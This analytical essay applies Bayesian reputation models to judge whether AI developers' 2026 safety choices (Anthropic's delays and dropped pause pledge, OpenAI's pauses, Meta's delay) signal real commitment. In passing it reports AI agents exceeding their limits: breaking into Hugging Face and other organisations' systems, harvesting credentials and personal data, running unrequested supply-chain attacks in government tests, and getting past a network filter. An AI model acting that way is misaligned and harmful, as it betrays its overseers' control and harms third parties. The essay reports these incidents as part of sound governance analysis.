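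Suppose a committed developer would make a given safety choice with probability 0.8 and an imitator with probability 0.4, a ratio of 2. Seeing a developer make the choice then doubles an observer's odds that the developer is committed. If she started at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, she moves to 2 to 1, or 0.67. If she started at 0.1, she moves only to 0.18. If the ratio were 1, she would learn nothing from the choice. She also learns something when a developer passes up the choice. Here, 20% of committed developers and 60% of imitators would do so, which lowers her probability from 0.5 to 0.25.

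An imitator may also make expensive safety choices, especially if it can easily afford them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, and outsiders can attempt a rough version of this calculation. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a quarter (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's figures from the prospectus. Delaying one model by a quarter would hurt its growth but wouldn't threaten its survival, so an imitator with that much cash could afford to spend heavily on building a reputation for safety.

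If outsiders can't check whether a developer made the sacrifice, they have only its claim to go on. Suppose committed developers tell the truth, but half of the imitators that made no sacrifice say they did. In the example, 80% of committed developers and 70% of imitators then make the claim, so hearing it raises the probability that a developer is committed from 0.5 to only 0.53.

An imitator loses less by making a safety choice that it can undo next month, because it remains free to betray later. Sharma points out that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the assessment only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. So in most cases,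 the people who order a pause can also end it.

Other motives narrow the gap between how often committed developers and imitators make a safety choice. If there is an even chance that something else, such as a regulator's threat, would have forced any developer to act, then 90% of committed developers and 70% of imitators act, and the observer raises her probability that the developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.56. But she shouldn't dismiss a choice just because she can think of a selfish reason for it, since she could do that for almost any choice. She has to judge how often that reason would have been enough by itself.

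The best way to check these guesses is to look at what other developers did in the same position. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026, a week after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Amodei has a stake in the comparison, but whether a developer does anything different in its products is a good test, and it applies to Anthropic too. The probabilities below are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

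### Two lists of nine

On 19 October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with Congress. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, answered two days later in a long post on X, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Calvin was really asking what kind of company Anthropic is.

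| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's reply, as Zvi summarises it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip team, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on speeding up AI research. | This is ordinary business that predates his call for the industry to pace itself. |
| It dropped its pledge to pause alone, and added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. | The company needed the flexibility. |
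| It told Congress that break-ins by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. It said that nobody can "do safety from second place". It drafted a bill that would override parts of state law. | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility. |

Amodei gave his own list of nine choices from the past year. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos models, and clashed with the Pentagon. Amodei had published an essay in June arguing that the government should be able to block model releases. The company had also backed controls on chip exports to China, refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, published long reports on the risks of its models, and put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. He wrote that these far outweighed Calvin's list. Zvi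 agrees that they were expensive, but thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them by other considerations, including some that weren't obvious to the public.

The complaints about growth depend on what a committed developer would do. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and he believes this works far better if that company is at the frontier. If he is right, committed developers would buy computing power as eagerly as imitators, and observers would learn nothing from the purchases. Suppose 95% of imitators would expand this way, and an observer starts with a 0.5 probability that the developer is committed. If the observer thinks 90% of committed developers would expand too, that probability barely changes, but if the observer thinks only 30% would, it falls to 0.24. Calvin and Amodei disagree about what a company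 sincerely concerned about safety would do, not about what Anthropic bought, and no reputation model can settle that disagreement.

The lists are also harder to add up than Amodei suggests. Five choices with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise an observer's probability that a developer is committed to safety from 0.5 to 0.88 if each were a separate test. But an imitator could make all five as part of a single plan to build a safety brand. The five would then be hardly more evidence than one, and the probability should stay near 0.6. Amodei also picked his company's best nine choices from a year, so the fair comparison is with the best nine that an imitator of Anthropic's size could have put together in that time.

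Such an imitator could easily have matched the stock contribution, because it only required money and the company is worth more than $1 trillion. The imitator could also have published long reports and a bold essay. The other choices need a closer look, and OpenAI made some similar ones.

### Holding back a model

Anthropic made its earliest sacrifice of this kind before it had a product. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products. CSET, in *Decoding Intentions*, interpreted the delay as a costly signal. The strength of that signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected. The delay proved enormously costly, since ChatGPT became the name most people know, but in 2022 few people foresaw how popular chatbots would be.

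An imitator that expected little from an early launch would have lost little by waiting. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for why it delayed the launch, and a young company might have lacked the staff or computing power to serve the public. On the other hand, Anthropic was then a small company with no safety brand to protect, so it had less reason to fake restraint than it has now. If half of committed developers and three in ten imitators would have waited, a committed developer was about 1.7 times as likely to wait as an imitator. The decision is also several years old, and Anthropic has far more at stake now.

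The Mythos delay was similar but public. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026. At first it offered them only to some partners working on cyber defence, and it made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". To judge the size of that sacrifice, Constantin points to Anthropic's statement in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic's lead in that field lasted about eight months, and most customers couldn't buy the model for half of that time.

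Amodei also argues that releasing the model to everyone would have been much more rational economically, but that is less clear. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals in March, the company would have faced lawsuits and furious regulators, and its customers might have been among the victims. The partners were probably also attractive to do business with. A patient imitator that expected its next models to be worth much more would have had good reason to wait for the safeguards. If the chance of limiting the release this way was 0.9 for a committed developer and 0.6 for an imitator, the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

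OpenAI faced much the same problem in September. It classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Outsiders can check this more easily than most precautions, because any customer can see what the model refuses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with the cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, tampering with software that others rely on, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

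Any developer had reason to restrict a model whose danger was that plain. OpenAI also gave up less than Anthropic did, because it could sell the rest of Astra while it withheld the cyber functions. It plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme. This could be responsible if the new users are defenders whose identity OpenAI has checked, but it makes the restriction easy to reverse. If a committed developer would have imposed the same restriction with probability 0.9, and an imitator with probability 0.75, the likelihood ratio in favour of commitment is 1.2.

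When two companies respond to the same danger in similar ways, as in these two cases, an observer should raise her estimate of how often imitators would respond that way, unless she is already sure that both companies are committed to safety.

### A shelved model and a late one

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

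A model like that is dangerous and a bad product. A firm that asks an AI agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to change the staff's passwords as well. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and its recent troubles gave it another. It lost an expected release, though perhaps not for long, since Zvi was already looking ahead to version 6.2 a month later. Outsiders can see that the model wasn't released, but they have to rely on reports of the tests to know why. An imitator that expected to be in business for years would probably have made the same decision. If the chance of holding the model back is 0.9 for a committed developer and 0.7 for an imitator, the likelihood ratio is 1.3.

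The evidence about Meta is thinner. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

Software launches often slip, and outsiders can't tell a safety delay from an engineering delay that a company later attributes to safety. They also don't know how much Meta lost by waiting. The claim was useful to Zuckerberg because a company that delays its own models when necessary seems to need less supervision. But a committed developer that distrusted industry-wide slowdowns could have said the same thing. The ratio is therefore close to 1, so the claim counts neither for nor against Meta.

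### Filters that turn customers away

Anthropic's models refuse many questions about biology in case the answer helps someone make a weapon. Amodei says the company has seen worrying results in tests of how much its models would help such a person, and has blocked possible attempts. Its filters are set to miss as few dangerous requests as possible, so they also stop many harmless ones. He admits that biologists joke about this and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive than Anthropic's.

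An imitator would also install some filters. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that would have to bear such a loss itself has a selfish reason to be careful.

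The evidence of commitment is therefore how far the filters go beyond what competitors think prudent. Biologists can check this by asking several companies' models the same harmless questions. Anthropic could loosen the filters at any time. Regular users would notice, but they might not know whether it had lowered its standards or made the filters more accurate. The company loses sales for as long as the filters are in place, so it has to keep choosing the precaution over the revenue. If a committed developer would go this far with probability 0.8 and an imitator with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 1.6.

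A developer can have strict filters and still enforce its rules less strictly elsewhere. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Its revenue over that period was about $33 billion, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company earns money from such customers while it investigates them, which gives it an incentive to let investigations drag on. However, a fair investigation takes time, and some of the breaches may have nothing to do with danger.

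### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", Nolan reports.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

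An observer shouldn't revise her view of Anthropic's motives with each ruling, because in February the company didn't know how the courts would decide or how fast its revenue would grow that year. Amodei says the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future. In October, Anthropic was still warning investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

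A company could also refuse for selfish reasons. Researchers might have resigned if the company had given in, and customers might have admired it for standing firm. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited the company's safety stance with helping it win over big business, although Morning Consult's survey found little sign of this. An imitator that sold little to the government might have decided its brand was worth more than the contracts.

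But few imitators would choose an open fight with a government that could restrict their business. They would more likely have looked for vague wording that let both sides claim success. A committed developer might also have compromised if it thought it could do more good by staying involved. If 60% of committed developers and 30% of imitators would have refused, the ratio is 2, the highest among these cases. For an observer who thinks half of the imitators would have refused, the ratio is only 1.2.

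Outsiders can check the refusal and its consequences in court records, though not everything the two sides said in private. Anthropic could still settle on the government's terms, but it would have to do so in public. A more serious limit of this evidence is that the dispute was about how a customer would use the models. A founder who sincerely opposes mass surveillance can still cut short her own company's tests when a rival is about to launch.

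### Supporting one law and drafting another

Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. He also says the company argued for a stronger version than the one California passed. Outsiders can see that Anthropic supported the law, but they know much less about what it asked for in private.

The law was less of a burden for Anthropic than it might have been for a company that had never published a safety framework, and it put the same duties on competitors. An imitator with a safety brand could have supported it for those reasons. If the probability of supporting the law is 0.8 for a committed developer and 0.6 for an imitator, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3.

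A company can ask Congress to override state laws, and the draft bill that provoked Calvin would have overridden parts of them. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi wrote that the draft had stronger transparency rules than the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress had introduced in the summer, but had weaker enforcement and overrode more state law. He concluded that Anthropic worried more that the government might enforce rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

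Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that common federal rules made sense for matters such as test disclosure and incident reporting. The draft would leave child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states. It was also meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Cimino promised to revise the language on state powers.

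Charlie Bullock, whom Zvi also quotes, was milder. He called the bill pretty reasonable and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as auditors' access to information. Its main weaknesses were that it gave officials almost no power to write new rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they distrusted the officials who would use them. Anthropic had reason to distrust those officials after February.

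Either type of developer might therefore have circulated the draft, though an imitator would have been somewhat more likely to. If 40% of committed developers and 60% of imitators would have circulated such a bill, the ratio is 0.67. Multiplying this by the ratio for SB 53 gives 0.89, so counting both bills leaves an observer's estimate roughly unchanged. Of the two bills, Amodei included only SB 53 in his list, and Calvin included only the draft.

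### Refusing Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic restricts sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that buy through third countries. Amodei believes Anthropic was the first frontier company to do so and is still the only one. He says it gave up significant short-term business to avoid helping China's military and intelligence services, but he doesn't say how much.

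The rule is public, but outsiders can't easily see how well Anthropic enforces it against a buyer that hides its owners. The company can also drop the rule at any time. The restriction may benefit Anthropic commercially by winning favour in Washington and making it harder for Chinese competitors to train cheaper models on Claude's answers, a practice called *distillation*. Amodei says distillation is generally not a major commercial threat to Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic has less commercial reason to prevent it, but he is not a neutral judge.

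The larger difficulty is that a developer's views about China are separate from its commitment to safety. An opportunistic founder may be a fierce patriot, and a founder committed to safety may think that selling to Chinese firms would make cooperation on safety easier. Even if observers are sure that the refusal was expensive and sincere, they learn little from it about whether Anthropic would honour a promise to test its models. If a committed developer had a 0.6 chance of refusing and an opportunistic one had a 0.5 chance, the refusal would multiply the odds that Anthropic is committed by only 1.2.

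Anthropic's support for chip export controls raises the same difficulty, although it may have been riskier. Amodei says it caused problems with industry partners the company depends on heavily. Zvi notes that OpenAI was withdrawing its own support for the controls.

### Stopping work after an incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

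Anthropic also halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks after four of its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An outside testing environment had given the models internet access by mistake. One model gained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and said it had found no evidence of models deliberately evading oversight.

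An imitator would almost certainly have stopped work too. After a public break-in, a company that carries on as before risks losing customers and inviting harsher rules. A senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information. Suppose there was a 75% chance that such pressure would have forced any developer to pause, and that otherwise 80% of committed developers and 40% of imitators would have done so. Then 95% of committed developers and 85% of imitators would pause, which makes a pause about 1.1 times as likely from a committed developer as from an imitator. This ratio is the same for both companies.

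The pauses may still have prevented further break-ins, whatever the motive. The break-ins are mainly evidence about competence, unless a company knew of the danger and carried on until someone outside found out.

A developer reveals more about its commitment when it does more than the pressure on it requires. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that an agent in training had got past a network filter and sent a question to an outside chatbot. If that was all that happened, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work over a breach that seems to have done little harm, and far fewer imitators would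 go that far. If the chance of such a pause were 0.7 for a committed developer and 0.45 for an imitator, it would be about 1.6 times as likely to come from the committed developer.

The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If that is right, the company faced a much more embarrassing disclosure, and the ratio falls back towards 1.1. An observer who can't tell which account is closer to the truth should use a figure in between.

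Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company disclosed this in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties, so the claim is more credible than it would be in a blog post. The Indian Express describes the delay separately from the break-ins, which makes it look less like a response to public pressure. But an imitator would have had nearly as much reason to wait, because every company wants to protect its most valuable property. If the chance of such a delay is 0.8 for a committed developer and 0.7 for an imitator, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

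Outsiders mostly hear about pauses that follow an incident, because the company then has to explain itself. As a result, the public record probably makes developers look more reactive than they are.

The table compares the cases on the five questions and gives the rough ratios worked out above. Anthropic has more rows partly because its chief executive published a list of its sacrifices, and the table may omit less publicised sacrifices by OpenAI and Meta.

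| Choice | Cost | Would an imitator pay it? | Can outsiders check? | Reversible? | Other motive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays first Claude | Early lead | Less likely | The delay, not the reason | No, the lead was lost | Lack of capacity | 1.7 |
| Anthropic delays Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Quite likely | Mostly | No, the time was lost | Fear of blame | 1.5 |
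| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber functions | Some sales | Likely | Yes, by testing | Easily | Fear of blame | 1.2 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | One release | Likely | The delay, not the tests | Yes | Poor product | 1.3 |
| Meta delays Muse | Unknown | Likely | Hardly | No, the time was lost | Ordinary delay, case against a slowdown | About 1 |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Continuing lost sales | Perhaps half would | Yes, by testing | Yes, visibly | Uninsurable losses | 1.6 |
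| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Federal business, legal risk | Less likely | Mostly | Yes, publicly | Staff and brand | 2 |
| Anthropic supports SB 53 | Political risk | Quite likely | Support, not lobbying | Only through new law | Same duties for rivals | 1.3 |
| Anthropic refuses Chinese-controlled firms | Undisclosed sales | About as likely | The rule, not its enforcement | Easily | Geopolitics, distillation | 1.2 |
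| OpenAI's August pause | Weeks of training | Very likely | Partly | Yes | Pressure after break-in | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's September pause | Open-ended halt | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Pressure after disclosures | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Anthropic's pauses after break-ins | Weeks of tests and training | Very likely | Partly | Yes | Pressure after break-ins | 1.1 |
| Anthropic delays training a new model | Over a month | Likely | Through its prospectus | No, the time was lost | Protecting its property | 1.1 |

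## Reading weakened and broken pledges

Observers may become more confident that a developer is committed to safety when it makes a sacrifice, and less confident when it weakens or breaks a pledge. In the two-type model, one broken promise shows that a developer is an imitator, because a committed developer never breaks one. Real developers seldom break a promise outright. More often they rewrite it, miss its deadline or let it lapse, and a sincere developer might sometimes do any of these.

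### Why a revision reveals less than a breach

Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release and is then found to have secretly skipped the tests. In the reputation model, the observer's probability that the developer is committed falls to zero, however good the earlier record was. Suppose instead that the developer announces it is replacing the promise with a weaker one. A committed developer might do that too, for instance after learning that the tests don't work. If 40% of committed developers and 80% of imitators would revise the promise in that position, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the observer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

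An imitator also gives something up when it revises a pledge openly. It gains from betrayal because the audience already trusts it, and announcing a change gives customers and staff time to leave. But a developer that can rewrite any promise before it becomes burdensome never has to break one. If the audience forgives each revision, an imitator can gain most of what betrayal would bring without revealing that it is an imitator.

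The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. An imitator revises a promise when keeping it is about to become burdensome, but a sincere developer also tends to discover the promise's faults at that point, because that is when it first tries to carry the promise out.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and removed in 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards against misuse and theft that a model at each level would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about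 to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic loosened the policy in small steps before it removed the pledge. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised to admit any such reduction publicly and to press the US government for regulation. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to need its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by insiders with wide access to the company's systems.

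Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause alone. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates the precautions it plans to take regardless of others from those it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It makes three promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
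|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' precautions, and delay until it can |
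| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic decides it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. None of the promises to delay applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless.

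Anthropic also took on new duties. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, though Anthropic (2026) called these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" when it announced the change. Outside experts must review any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and to approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contained the promises about rivals.

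Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the pledge. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

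Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone and that it made little sense to bind the company while competitors pressed ahead. He denied that the change was a U-turn, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

Critics answer that the promise mattered only if it held under competition. A developer with no close rival loses little by pausing, so almost any developer would keep the promise then. Outsiders learn something from a kept promise only when a rival is about to overtake the developer, because pausing would then mean giving up its lead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* adds that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones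 within months, so its retreat could spread in the same way.

Kaplan and the critics can both be right, because he is arguing about what a lone pause would do for the world and they are arguing about what outsiders could infer from the pledge. A pledge can be good evidence of a developer's motives while the developer stands by it, even if keeping it is unwise.

### A promise that depended on rivals

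Anthropic may have been willing all along to pause as long as others did too. A developer like this is a *conditional promiser*. Unlike an imitator, it cares about the outcome.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A developer that pauses loses 10 if its rivals carry on and 3 if they pause too. A conditional promiser values the drop in risk at 4 if it pauses alone and at 30 if everyone pauses. It won't pause alone, because it would lose 10 and gain only 4. If its rivals have paused, joining them gives it 30 minus 3, or 27. Carrying on would give it 20, from a lead worth 5 and a smaller drop in risk worth 15, so it joins them. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each player will do its part once it is sure that the others will do theirs.

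An imitator gives no weight to the risk. It loses 3 by joining the pause and gains 5 by carrying on, so it joins only if it would otherwise face a penalty of more than 8.

If Anthropic is a conditional promiser, it should restore its pledge when its rivals accept the same terms. An observer would learn most from this if the terms were still weakly enforced, because a severe penalty would lead imitators to do the same.

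Anthropic's own account and the exception it added in 2024 both give this reading some support. Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. But this also means Anthropic published a pledge without the condition while doubting that it could keep it alone. Customers and recruits could judge only what it had published, so they credited it with a stronger promise than it may have meant.

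Anthropic has since promised in writing to match careful rivals, but only if *every* competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety. One reckless competitor would therefore release Anthropic from the promise. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, all five would be careful only 33% of the time. A company that sincerely made a conditional promise would want to make the condition easier to meet, perhaps by naming the rivals that count or by backing a law that binds them all.

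The promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead is a cleaner test, because the company could not use competition as a reason to continue. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, which weakens the test.

### An imitator near its break

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing and no longer finds useful. In AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, she called the revision a strategic announcement that Anthropic was open for business. Her description of the company is close to the imitator in the reputation models.

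The sequence of revisions fits her view fairly well. Anthropic made small exceptions while the pledge was easy to keep and removed it when stricter levels were approaching. The company acknowledges this, but describes it as honesty about a problem it foresaw.

Some of the evidence fits an imitator less well. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It says it considered this and decided it would undermine the intent of the policy. An imitator would have found this option attractive, since few outsiders could have judged whether the definitions were too weak. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month, and an imitator would be unlikely to choose that time to start a dispute with its own government.

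If Khlaaf is right, the remaining promises should weaken one at a time as each begins to constrain Anthropic. The company would have a particular reason to put off declaring any model highly capable, because that label triggers its promises to delay and can trigger an outside review. It would also keep saying that its rivals were close behind. That might be true, so an observer should compare such statements with what the company tells investors about its lead.

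The revision does little to distinguish a conditional promiser from an imitator, because both would probably have dropped the pledge. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for 200 hypothetical developers that made a promise like Anthropic's and came under the same pressure.

| Kind of developer | Number | Chance of dropping the pledge | Number that drop it | Share of those that drop it |
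|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would pause alone | 50 | 10% | 5 | 4% |
| Would pause if rivals did | 50 | 70% | 35 | 29% |
| Imitator | 100 | 80% | 80 | 67% |

An observer who counts both of the first two kinds as committed lowers her probability that the developer is committed from 50% to 33%. An observer who counts only developers that would pause alone lowers hers from 25% to 4%. The odds between conditional promisers and imitators hardly change. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the revision and every number in the table, yet disagree about whether the revision was damning, because they disagree about which kind of developer deserves to be called safe.

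### A developer whose motives have changed

The developer may have been sincere when it made the promise but changed since then. In the 1982 models, a player's type never changes, but economists have also studied models in which it can.

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a firm whose owner may be competent or inept. A competent owner can choose to work hard or to slack, while an inept one can only do poor work. Customers see how well the product turned out, which depends partly on luck. Now and then the owner leaves and sells the firm's name, and customers don't find out who bought it.

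The chance of a hidden sale makes a good record less reliable, but it also gives the firm a reason to keep working hard. If the owner could never change, a long run of good products would leave customers almost certain that the firm was competent. They would blame any bad product on luck, and the firm could slack off. When a sale is always possible, customers may take a bad product as a sign of a new and worse owner, so a competent firm has to keep proving itself.

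Mailath and Samuelson also asked who would want to buy a good reputation. Competent buyers are most likely to choose an average reputation, which they can build up. Inept buyers do better with a very good one that they can use up, or with a poor one. By loose analogy, the developer with the best reputation for safety may be especially attractive to people who would use that reputation up.

*Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models governments whose hidden type can change from one period to the next. A betrayal shows the public that the government is currently opportunistic. Trust then returns only gradually, as people start to think that a better government may have taken over. In the model's equilibrium, opportunistic governments betray at unpredictable times.

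A rough calculation shows how slowly a reputation can recover. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that new people take charge of a developer, and half of these newcomers are committed to safety. Just after a proven betrayal, an observer puts the probability of commitment at zero. If she learns nothing from the developer's later conduct, she should raise it to 5% after one year, 20% after five and 33% after ten.

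On this view, a betrayal today doesn't show that earlier sacrifices were fake. Whoever held back the first Claude in 2022 may have been sincere, even if the people now in charge would not do the same.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there in February 2026, so there was little evidence of a change of people. Their motives could have shifted as the company grew, but outsiders would find that much harder to see. If motives have changed, several unrelated policies should loosen within a short time, and people who cared about the old promises should object or leave. One researcher left in September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. One resignation from a staff of thousands is weak evidence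 that motives have changed, though a steady stream of them would be much stronger.

### The share listing

A stock-market listing brings in new owners and makes existing staff rich, so it is a likely time for motives to change. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private placement, making it the largest on record, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17, up from an offer price of $83, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and similar claims.

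The new owners have little formal power. The founders' special share outvotes them on most matters, and the industrial partners in the private placement hold shares that generally carry no vote, as Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* explains. The listing is more likely to affect the company's pledges through its staff. It made thousands of employees millionaires, Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports, and they will be able to sell shares in stages around the company's first earnings reports. Some may then leave, and those who stay may watch the share price more closely. It is therefore especially useful to track who leaves in 2027 and whether policy changes follow.

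At the Nasdaq, Amodei said that the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". A company with over $100 billion in new money can afford a longer delay, but Anthropic didn't drop its pledge for lack of money. It said that a lone pause would leave the world less safe, and the listing doesn't affect that argument. After listing, a conditional promiser would therefore have no new reason to restore the pledge, while an imitator that had been behaving well to impress investors would have less reason to continue.

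### The MisAnthropic Statement

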